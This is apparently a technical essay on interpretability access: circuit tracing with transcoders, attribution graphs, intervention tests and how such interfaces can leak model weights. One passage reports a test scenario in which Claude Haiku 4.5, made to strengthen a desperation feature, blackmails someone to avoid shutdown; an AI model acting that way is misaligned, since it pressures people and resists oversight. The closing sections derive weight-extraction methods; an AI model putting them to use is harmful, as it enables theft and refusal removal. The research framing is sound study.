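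A custom loss doesn't stop the gradient from passing through the MLP blocks. Suppose the first entry of the MLP output in the worked example rises by 2 for every unit added to the first entry of its input. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient at the embedding of position 1 is (0.5, 0) from the direct path plus (1, 0) from the path through the MLP block. The edge from that embedding grows from 0.5 to 1.5, and the four edges add up to 4.0. The extra 1.0 comes from counting part of the MLP output twice, once for the feature and error term that make it up and again for the embedding that helped produce it.

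The derivative of an MLP block also changes with its input, so an attribution that passes through the original block holds only for the prompt at hand and can't be split into an activation and a fixed weight. Dunefsky and colleagues give this as a main reason for using transcoders.

Finally, training gradients are computed for the model's parameters and sum the effects of all positions in the text. Other endpoints return gradients only at the input embeddings. In the worked example, even a correctly frozen pass of that kind would give only the two embedding edges, 0.5 and 0.8, and leave 1.7 of the 3.0 unexplained.

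Ordinary gradients are still useful for a quick survey. In attribution patching, which Nanda describes in *Attribution Patching*, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and an altered one, then runs one backward pass from a single measure of the output. Multiplying each activation's gradient by the difference between its two values estimates how swapping in the other value would change that measure. These three passes give an estimate for every activation in the model. However, each estimate combines all the routes to the output, so it provides little information about which feature acted on which. It also relies on the model being roughly linear over the whole change. Hanna and colleagues describe such estimates as faster but lower in quality.

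*GIM* (2025) identifies another weakness caused by the softmax. When several positions with large attention weights carry similar information, lowering the score of one has little effect because the others make up for it. Ordinary gradients then underestimate all of them. The paper changes the rules of the backward pass to correct for this and reports more faithful results than existing methods on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Circuit tracing with frozen patterns avoids the problem only by leaving attention scores out of the graph. Since both methods need modified backward passes, an interface that let users set their own rules would support more than one kind of research.

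### What a graph costs

Each target needs its own backward pass, so the computation grows with the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default and runs 256 backward passes at a time, according to its PyPI documentation page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. A full graph with ten logits therefore takes 30 batches. Hanna and Ameisen report times from seconds for Qwen-3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. They used per-layer transcoders and mostly short prompts.

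Each pass also takes less compute than a training pass, because it computes no gradients for the weights and skips the inside of the MLP blocks, which usually hold most of a model's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradient therefore doesn't go through the router or the experts. The library already lists a CLT for one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

The transcoder can take up more memory than the model. *circuit-tracer* keeps the decoders on disk by default and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

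Long prompts are harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a prompt of about 75 tokens reaches the default limit. The number of backward passes grows in proportion to prompt length, but the table of edges grows with the square of the length. At four bytes per edge, a full table takes 400 MB for 10,000 features, or about 100 tokens, and would take 40 GB for 1,000 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues list scaling to thousands of tokens as an open problem. Even for short sequences, Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because of the computation needed to generate graphs.

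Building the graph adaptively avoids many of these passes. The software starts from the logits, finds their incoming edges, and estimates which features most influence the output. Those features become the next targets, and their incoming edges improve the estimate. The process repeats until the graph reaches a set size. Features that never become targets keep their outgoing edges to those that did, but they have no incoming edges to explain their values, so the software counts them as errors when it estimates influence.

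When the graph is built adaptively, each round of targets depends on the edges found in earlier rounds, so the researcher can't submit all the starting vectors in advance. The server has to either keep the frozen values from the forward pass between requests or select the targets itself.

### Pruning

Even a graph limited to 7,500 features is far too large to read. Pruning ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. It takes the matrix A of edges, made positive and scaled so that each node's inputs sum to one, as for the completeness and replacement scores. Entries of A² then give the influence along two-step paths, entries of A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

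B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore covers paths of every length. Each node's score is its influence on the logits in B, weighted by the probability of each logit.

The algorithm keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence. It then recalculates the scores on the smaller graph and keeps the top edges that together account for 98% of the remaining influence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. With their defaults, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

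A researcher can get a small graph by training a very sparse transcoder or by pruning harder. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two worked best. They recommend training the transcoder so that 5 to 10 times as many features are active as the researcher wants in the final graph, then pruning the extra ones.

Pruning needs nothing more from the model. It happens after the backward passes, so it makes the graph easier to read but doesn't reduce the computation needed to build it.

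### Edges without a backward pass

The edge formula contains only multiplication and addition, so a researcher with the right numbers can compute it without the software that calculates gradients. Dunefsky and colleagues did this. For two features at the same position, they multiply the source's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. When an attention head lies between, the contribution from position j to a target at position i is

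Aᵢⱼ · (OVᵀ vₜ) · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector the head reads at position j. The vector OVᵀ vₜ acts as a new encoder vector at the earlier position, so the researcher can repeat the calculation from there. In the worked example, this is the step that turned (0, 1) into (2, 0).

Their algorithm keeps only the largest contributions at each step. This limits the number of paths but can lose an effect spread over many small contributions, whereas a backward pass includes them all. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents the Jacobian as an improvement to this formula that makes the attributions more reliable.

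Someone with the OV matrices and gains, plus the exported patterns and denominators, could avoid the loss by computing the full layer-by-layer sum on their own machine. The provider would then not need to run the backward passes, but it would have to release the OV matrices and gains.

Forward passes can give the same edges if the interface gives the researcher enough write access. The researcher removes one feature's contribution from the MLP outputs, holds the attention patterns, denominators and all other contributions at their original values, and measures how much each later preactivation changes. In the worked example, removing the feature changes the MLP output at position 1 from (3.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2), and the target's preactivation falls from 3.0 to 1.5, so the edge is 1.5. This value is exact, apart from rounding, because the frozen model is linear.

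Each forward pass of this kind gives all the edges out of one source, whereas a backward pass gives all the edges into one target. Forward passes are a poor fit for adaptive building, which works back from the output, because the researcher would have to test every feature, error term and token before knowing which ones matter.

### Global weights

An attribution graph explains one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Dunefsky and colleagues raise the same issue with their feature for Polish surnames. If a test on one prompt shows that this feature activates some later feature, the researcher still doesn't know whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature always has this effect.

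Global weights address this by leaving the prompt out of the calculation. For two CLT features, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

Vₛₜ = (Σₗ dₛₗ) · vₜ

with the sum over the same layers as in the edge formula. This is the part of the connection that runs straight through the residual stream at one position. It needs only the transcoder, so a researcher who has one can compute virtual weights without any further access to the model.

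If the encoder reads the stream after normalization, the researcher also needs the learned gains, unless the encoder has absorbed them in training. On a given prompt, the normalization denominator then scales all of a target's virtual weights at the target's position by the same factor. This doesn't change which sources matter most to one target, but it makes comparisons between targets less reliable. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses the plain dot product for its edges as an approximation.

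Virtual weights also leave out attention. In the worked example, the decoder vector (1, 0) and the encoder vector (0, 1) have a dot product of zero, so the virtual weight is zero. The edge is still 1.5 because all of the feature's effect goes through the attention head. A global weight for that route would need to include the OV matrix, and the attention weight that scales it would still vary from prompt to prompt.

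A larger problem is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature for saying the name of a game and found that many of its strongest connections were to unrelated concepts. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked which connected pairs were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion of pairs were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of those pairs might be active together on rarer text.

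One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over a large body of text, and the name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For the game feature, ranking by this measure brought many more connections that are understandable to the top of the list. Computing it requires running the encoders on MLP inputs from a corpus, but no backward passes. However, some pairs with tiny virtual weights score high because they are often active together, so the ranking partly reflects the text rather than the model's wiring. The measure also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

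The other remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 prompts, covering every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one of the numbers connect to "lookup table" features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup table features connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. The same structure had appeared in the attribution graph for 36 + 59, and the global weights extend it to other sums. Choosing the features still requires MLP inputs for the 10,000 prompts, but the weights between features come from the transcoder alone.

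## Interventions that test a graph

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. The test needs write access to the original model, for these reasons:

1. The graph describes a model in which a transcoder has replaced the MLP blocks.
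2. On the traced prompt, that model's output matches the original's, but the error terms guarantee the match however poor the transcoder is.
3. A claim such as "the model answered Austin because it had identified Texas" implies that the original model would have answered differently if its Texas features had been weaker.
4. Activations recorded from an unchanged run can't confirm this. Someone has to weaken those features inside the original model and look at the answer.

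Changing the prompt is only a partial substitute for an intervention. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the state, but it also changes everything else the model associates with the two cities. Even a replacement model that matched the original's output on every input, which *How Far Can Observation Take Us* calls observational faithfulness, could produce those outputs by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which return the same list by different steps. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanisms as the model it replaces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), puts claims about features on a six-level scale and requires an intervention for those near the top.

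### Constrained patching

Suppose a researcher wants to multiply the activation of feature s by a factor M. The researcher runs the prompt unchanged and records the MLP output yₗ at each layer in a chosen range. The new outputs are

ỹₗ = yₗ + (M − 1) · aₛ · dₛₗ

where aₛ is the feature's recorded activation and dₛₗ its decoder vector for layer l. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it. The researcher then runs the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped to these values, which means that they stay there whatever the blocks' inputs are. After the last layer in the range, the MLP blocks compute their outputs as usual and can react to the change. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout, as in the graph.

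Adding the change to each layer's output while the model runs is simpler than clamping the outputs, but it can count the effect twice. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 into the residual stream, and layer 3 reads that and writes another 1. A CLT might represent both writes with one feature whose decoder vectors add 1 at each layer. Removing the feature should lower the total from 2 to 0. But if the researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2, layer 3 reads 0 and writes 0. Subtracting 1 there as well makes its output −1, so the total falls by 3 instead of 2. Clamping both outputs to 0 gives the correct total of 0.

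The drawback of clamping is that the researcher must choose where the range of layers ends. If the range ends too early, it misses some of the feature's writes. If it runs to the last layer, no MLP block is left to respond and the experiment tests nothing. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say DA" and similar features from layer 13 onward. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended beyond it.

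### Iterative patching

In iterative patching, the features inside the range can also change. After each change, the researcher runs the encoders on the altered residual stream to get new feature values, then uses the decoders to compute the next MLP output. At the end of the range, the researcher passes the altered residual stream back into the original model.

Iterative patching includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching overwrites, but it computes them with the transcoder, and errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for validating a graph. The test is also partly circular, because it uses the transcoder to predict the effects of an intervention meant to check the transcoder's own mechanism. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in *circuit-tracer*, so users who want the stricter test have to select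 constrained patching.

### What the interface has to write

| | Constrained patching | Iterative patching |
|---|---|---|
| Record first | MLP outputs in the range, attention patterns | The same, plus MLP inputs for the features and error terms |
| Write | An MLP output at every layer in the range and every position | The altered residual stream at the end of the range |
| Hold fixed | Attention patterns in all heads | Attention patterns in all heads |
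| When the values are known | Before the second run | Layer by layer, during the run |
| Read afterwards | MLP inputs at later layers, logits | The same |

The fourth row matters most for a researcher outside the provider. For constrained patching, the researcher can compute every value in advance and send them all in one request. For iterative patching, the value at each layer depends on the result of the layer before, so either the transcoder has to run on the provider's server or the researcher and the server have to exchange data at every layer.

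Six layers of MLP outputs for a 100-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B take up less than 3 MB, and the researcher could send only the positions that change if the server filled in the others from its recorded run. The interface has to be able to replace a value, because only adding a vector to whatever the model is computing would bring back the double counting.

The server can hold the attention patterns fixed without storing them, as in the backward pass. It computes the patterns from the unchanged run's queries and keys and applies them to the altered run's values.

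### From Austin to Sacramento

Hanna and colleagues ran a constrained test on Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer. A second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, had a matching group of California features.

They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The original values must come from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a feature that is off leaves it off. The intervention covered layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The model's top answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 0.441, to Sacramento, at 0.303, and Austin fell to 0.087.

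The model named the capital of California, not just any Californian city, which is good evidence that these features carry information about the state. The test is weaker evidence for the steps that follow. *circuit-tracer* numbers Gemma's 26 layers from 0 to 25, so only the last four MLP blocks could change in response. Much of the shift may have come directly from the rewritten outputs, which attention carried to the last word. The factors are also large, and the experiment had no control with equally strong changes to unrelated features.

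The library can also continue an intervention while the model generates text. Hanna and colleagues set features for Spanish to −2 times their values at every position after the start marker, and Gemma continued "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in English instead of Spanish. This requires an interface that can change activations at each generated token as well as on the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues got a more specific result on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths predict, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model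 answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The researchers also call their validation "very coarse". They usually change a whole group of features at once, try several end layers and report the one with the largest effect. They often need strong negative factors because setting a feature to zero changes too little. In the acronym graph, reversing the single "say _A" feature barely affected the answer, and it took a factor of −5 to change it. A successful result is easier to get this way than if they fixed the strength and the layers in advance.

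### What a successful test confirms

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C promoting the token X. If a researcher suppresses A and B falls, this is weak evidence for the edge from A to B, because B was almost certain to fall. The edge was calculated from A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and the attention patterns, and the intervention uses the same numbers. When the intervention's layer range extends to B's layer, no MLP block in between can react, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed.

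Whether C and X also fall is the informative result. C will fall because of B only if the original MLP blocks respond to the change in B's input as the transcoder predicts. The range therefore has to end before B's layer, or the clamped outputs will hide the response.

To test more than selected cases, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated (set to zero) every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They compared the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph assigned to that pair. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In a similar test on the model's output, total influence predicted the effect of an ablation better than direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

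A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a fairly good guide to which features matter, but the correlation has two weaknesses as a test of mechanism. The researchers compared absolute values, so a pair counts as a match even if the graph shows excitation and the ablation shows inhibition. They also clamped each feature's own layer and the next two, so ablating a feature could have only a direct effect on targets in the next three layers. The graph's value for that effect is nearly correct by construction, so these pairs probably raise the correlation.

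A stricter test compares how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. The researchers disturbed one token position of the 18-layer model at a time by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction or changing an earlier feature. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over more layers, the directions of the responses gradually diverged, and their sizes diverged so badly that the researchers call the effect potentially catastrophic.

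Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and worse at predicting their size. PLTs predicted direction about as well as CLTs, and their errors in size started lower but grew slightly faster. A provider or researcher who judged a transcoder by reconstruction error alone could therefore choose the one whose graphs make worse predictions.

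### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

Olah's toy model shows how this can happen within a single layer. The model takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two features for each number. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer. The model has no such feature, but the transcoder learned it because using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

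In this example, penalizing differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the MLP block removed the extra feature. On a real model, this remedy would require more access, because it needs derivatives of the MLP block itself throughout training. Olah presents it as promising but doubts that matching the derivatives perfectly would be desirable in a model with superposition.

A CLT can go wrong across layers as well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small hand-built network that computes

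(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer each detect one way a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 only when a is 1 and b is −1. One neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer through their second-layer decoder vectors. A graph made with this CLT has arrows directly from the inputs to the answer, although the real network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. A PLT can't skip the second step this way, because its first-layer features can't write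 to the second layer, and in the experiment it recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut, because the penalty on an active feature grows more slowly than the number of layers it writes to. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a length of √4 = 2 when joined into one vector, but would count as 4 if they belonged to separate features. Once a feature is active in an early layer, using it to reconstruct a later layer's output therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in that later layer. The training rule of Zhuo and colleagues may leave the same incentive in place, because the CLT still learns how to distribute active features among the layers.

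Whether an intervention exposes the shortcut depends on the range. Suppose the answer for an input is true and, for simplicity, that one CLT feature writes both the intermediate values and the answer.

- If the researcher removes the feature's writes at both layers, the answer disappears. The graph predicts this, but the clamped second-layer output guarantees it.
- If the researcher removes only the first-layer write, the graph predicts that the answer survives, since it comes from the second decoder vector. In the real network it disappears, because the second-layer neuron has lost its input.

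Only the narrower intervention can show that the graph is wrong. A researcher who just checks whether suppressing the feature weakens the answer would count both results as successes. The toy model paper likewise recommends breaking the connection between layers and checking whether the behaviour survives.

### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

The researchers describe their evidence from language models as preliminary. They trained a CLT and matching PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs the contribution grew steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because it used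 ready-made transcoders that came from different teams and had different activation functions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of a feature's total decoder length that goes to layers after its own. In open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share was generally over 80% for features that don't resemble a single neuron. This would be expected if CLTs skip steps, but also if many concepts persist from early layers to late ones, which is what CLTs are supposed to capture.

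A case study on Gemma 2 2B gives more direct evidence. The model completes a passage of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the PLT graph, features for words about selling combine with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and looks like plain memorization. When the researchers multiplied the verb features by −0.7, the model wrote "selling" instead. The same features had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so these features can't be specific to the MIT text. This suggests that the CLT missed something the model uses, though nobody knows the true circuit, and the PLT graph could be wrong in other ways.

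The interpretability company Goodfire found a similar hint in GPT-2 small, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Goodfire's CLT had features for large numbers, but one influential feature contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, like an entry in a lookup table. Goodfire chose its features from this one prompt and ran no interventions, so the narrow feature could be an artefact of that choice.

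One objection to the toy model is that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, answers that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The objection has some merit for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but less for an auditor who wants to know whether a model carried out the reasoning it wrote down. A stronger objection is that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 possible inputs but may be impossible for most of what a language model does.

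The proposed remedies are also unproven. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that four vectors of length 1 would count as 4. Hansen tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That may be because the tanh in the penalty levels off, so a strongly active feature receives about the same penalty however many layers it writes to. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also mean CLTs take less compute to train.

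### What a graph is worth without write access

With a read-only interface that also ran the necessary backward passes, a researcher could build a complete graph but couldn't test it on the original model. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show that the labels in such a graph can mislead. Two CLT features were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?", and both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second did matter when the question asked for the hexadecimal code for green.

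They then tested how well such differences can be predicted without intervening. They used 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Given the usual information about each feature (the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes), Opus scored 0.446. Adding the later features that each candidate connects to, ranked by the weights that account for how often features are active together, improved the score to 0.355. A researcher can compute those weights with read access alone, but the predictions are still poor.

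These groups were deliberately difficult, and Opus didn't see an attribution graph for the prompt. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that graph influence would do better on ordinary features. A read-only graph is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, and a researcher can sometimes refute it by checking whether its features behave as expected on new prompts. But the 0.72 came from interventions on Anthropic's own models. Without write access, an outsider can't check whether the figure holds for another model and transcoder.

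In a safety audit, it matters whether a feature can change what the model does. Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The downstream connections had already pointed to that feature, but only the intervention showed that it could change the model's behavior.

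## What the required outputs reveal about the weights

A provider could offer all the access described so far, for reading, writing and backward passes, and still keep the weights on its own servers. Users would then depend on the provider for every answer, whereas anyone who holds the weights can run the model anywhere, train away its refusals and pass on copies, and the provider can't undo any of this. Keeping the weights private while offering access is usually called structured access, and it is meant to preserve that difference. Under the definition that Bucknall and Trager quote, it also has to prevent users from reproducing the system.

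Every required output depends on the weights, and enough outputs can reveal them. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt et al., 2018) gives the simplest case. A model that computes f(x) = w · x has the gradient w at every input, so a single gradient query reveals the whole model. Large networks are harder to recover, mainly because nonlinearities make it hard to separate the effects of individual weights. Circuit tracing removes much of this difficulty because it bridges some of the nonlinearities and freezes the rest.

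### Copies of the MLP blocks

Anyone with the MLP inputs and outputs needed to train a CLT could also use them to train a copy of each MLP block. The CLT is already a rough copy of these blocks. Predicting an MLP's output from its input is harder than compressing the output itself, and *Gemma Scope* reports that transcoders damaged a Gemma model's predictions more than autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs did.

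The measured errors suggest that the copy is poor. For their largest CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues report normalized errors of 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If these are squared errors, as is usual, the typical error is about a third as large as the signal on the 18-layer model and nearly half as large on Haiku. Errors of this size at every layer help explain why the 18-layer replacement model's output differed from the original's on half of the test prompts, even though it kept the original's attention layers and embeddings, which a CLT needs to produce text.

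A researcher who also trains Lorsa, the sparse substitute for attention, has rough copies of both the attention and the MLP in every layer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) did this for a chess model, and the average error in each layer was less than 30% of the output's length. In a language model, an outsider can read the embeddings from the start of the residual stream. Combining them with these copies would make a complete model, although it would probably write badly.

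These errors don't limit what a thief could do with the data, because they come partly from sparsity, which a thief doesn't need. A thief could instead train an ordinary dense network of the same shape as the original block. In Llama 3.1 8B, a block has three matrices connecting 4,096 stream entries with 14,336 neurons, or about 176 million weights. Each token supplies 4,096 output numbers, so about 43,000 tokens give as many equations as there are unknowns. Zhuo and colleagues used 3.2 billion tokens to train a CLT on a model of similar size.

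The block's nonlinearity makes the equations hard to solve, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee a solution. Training might instead find a network that has different weights but behaves almost the same on ordinary text, which would be good enough for most thieves.

Tracing circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, would reveal more about the weights. If the interface returns the neurons' activations, the MLP output is a linear function of known values, and the only unknown is the block's final matrix. About 14,336 sufficiently varied tokens are then enough to determine that matrix.

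*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear attack of this kind. It targets a form of encrypted inference in which, to save time, the user's computer receives intermediate activations and does the nonlinear steps itself. The user therefore sees what enters and leaves every weight matrix. The server shuffles the entries of each vector before sending it, but the researchers undid this by repeating a prompt and matching entries with nearly equal values. They then solved for the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2, up to a reordering that doesn't affect what the model computes. They estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar per model at commercial prices.

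The recovered GPT-2 was much worse than the original at first, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.9 compared with 21.1. Fine-tuning for at most six minutes lowered its perplexity to 21.2. The result doesn't transfer directly to a CLT interface, which hides the neuron values inside each block, and Li and colleagues say that recovery gets less accurate as models grow. But it shows that an inaccurate copy can be a very good starting point for fine-tuning.

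### Solving for the attention matrices

Attention is more exposed than the MLP blocks. The argument here is a derivation from the equations of attention, not a reported attack. For one layer, let Aₕᵢⱼ be the weight that head h at position i puts on position j, and xⱼ the normalized stream at j. Define

zₕᵢ = Σⱼ Aₕᵢⱼ xⱼ

which is the average of the stream vectors that the head attends to. The attention output at position i is then

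outputᵢ = Σₕ OVₕ zₕᵢ

A researcher with the exported patterns and the attention inputs can compute every zₕᵢ. The attention output is the difference between two readings of the residual stream. Only the OV matrices remain unknown, and the equation is linear in them, so ordinary least-squares regression can find them.

Gemma 2 2B has 8 heads and a width of 2,304, so each entry of the output depends on 8 × 2,304 = 18,432 unknowns. Each token gives one equation per entry, so solving for the unknowns takes at least 18,432 tokens, or 18 passages of 1,024 tokens. The same passages can be used for all 26 layers. Li and colleagues used 16 times the theoretical minimum number of queries to get stable solutions, which here would be about 300,000 tokens.

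The regression works under these conditions:

- The heads have to attend differently. If two heads always have the same pattern, the data determine only the sum of their OV matrices, though a working copy needs nothing more.
- The attended vectors have to vary in every direction. The fit is unreliable along directions that hardly vary in the data.
- The researcher has to account for any normalization after attention. Gemma 2 has one, and if the interface doesn't return its denominator, each token adds one unknown but still supplies 2,304 equations.

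An outsider who needs the OV matrices to compute edges from exported attention patterns could get them with this regression, then build graphs without running backward passes on the server. Extracting the weights would be a normal step in the outsider's research.

The patterns also contain information about the query and key matrices. Dividing one attention weight by another cancels the softmax's shared divisor:

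log(Aᵢⱼ / Aᵢₖ) = xᵢᵀ W (xⱼ − xₖ)

Here W is the product of a head's query and key matrices, and the equation is again linear. W has about 5.3 million entries in Gemma 2 2B, and a passage of 1,024 tokens gives roughly half a million equations, so it takes at least about 11 passages to get as many equations as entries. This works only if the smallest attention weights aren't lost to rounding. The fit is more complicated in models where W changes with the distance between tokens.

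If a provider exported queries and keys instead, to save space on long prompts, the weights would be even easier to recover. Each query or key is a weight matrix times the normalized stream, apart from any rotation or further normalization, so 2,304 varied tokens would be enough.

### Reading the OV matrices from gradients

Keeping the attention patterns on the server doesn't protect the OV matrices if the interface returns gradients. This too is a derivation. On a one-token prompt, each head has only one position to attend to, so every attention weight is 1. The rule for carrying a gradient g back through one layer's attention becomes

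g(before) = g(after) + Σₕ OVₕᵀ g(after) / n

where n is the normalization denominator. The frozen Jacobian across the attention is therefore the identity plus the sum of the layer's OV matrices, transposed and divided by n.

To find row k of this summed OV matrix, a researcher runs a backward pass from a vector with 1 in entry k and 0 everywhere else, subtracts that vector from the result, and multiplies by n. The full matrix takes one pass per row, or 2,304 passes for Gemma 2 2B, which is fewer than the 7,500 that a single graph can use at *circuit-tracer*'s default limit.

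For example, the one head in the small example from the section on backward passes has a denominator of 2 and an OV matrix that sends (x, y) to (0, 2x). On a one-token prompt, a pass from (1, 0) returns (1, 0), and a pass from (0, 1) returns (1, 1). Subtracting the starting vectors leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying these by 2 gives (0, 0) and (2, 0), which are the two rows of the OV matrix.

The interface has to accept any starting vector and return whole gradient vectors from both sides of the attention step. Circuit tracing already reads the gradient at every layer's MLP output. Because the stop-gradient blocks every path through the MLPs, the gradients at neighbouring layers differ only by the attention step between them. In principle, 2,304 independent backward passes from the top of the model therefore cover all the layers below, although rounding errors could build up.

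Banning one-token prompts wouldn't help, because the first token of any prompt can attend only to itself. A longer prompt reveals more, because different pairs of positions weight the heads differently. Someone who has the attention patterns can use those differences to separate the sum into each head's contribution.

A researcher making only ordinary requests can combine the gradients from a graph with the patterns to get linear equations in the same matrices. A prompt of 75 tokens with 7,500 targets supplies more equations than unknowns for layers in the middle of the model, though some may be redundant.

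The result includes the learned gains of the normalizations, which someone copying the model doesn't need to separate out. It doesn't include the query and key matrices or anything inside the MLP blocks, which usually hold most of the model's parameters.

### Published extraction attacks

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-token step on a single attention head that takes any vectors as input and returns one number. With an input of length one, the attention weight is 1, so d queries reveal the head's output weights, where d is the width. Inputs of length two then reveal the query-key matrix, as each query gives one linear equation in its entries. Recovering all the weights takes on the order of d² queries, or fewer when the query-key matrix has low rank, as it does in most real heads.

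*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this to H heads when the user sees only the sum of their outputs. The method separates the heads by repeating one token different numbers of times, and it uses 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With Gemma 2 2B's dimensions, that would be about 170 million queries for one layer. The proof assumes exact outputs and freely chosen input vectors, which a normal text interface doesn't allow but write access to the residual stream could.

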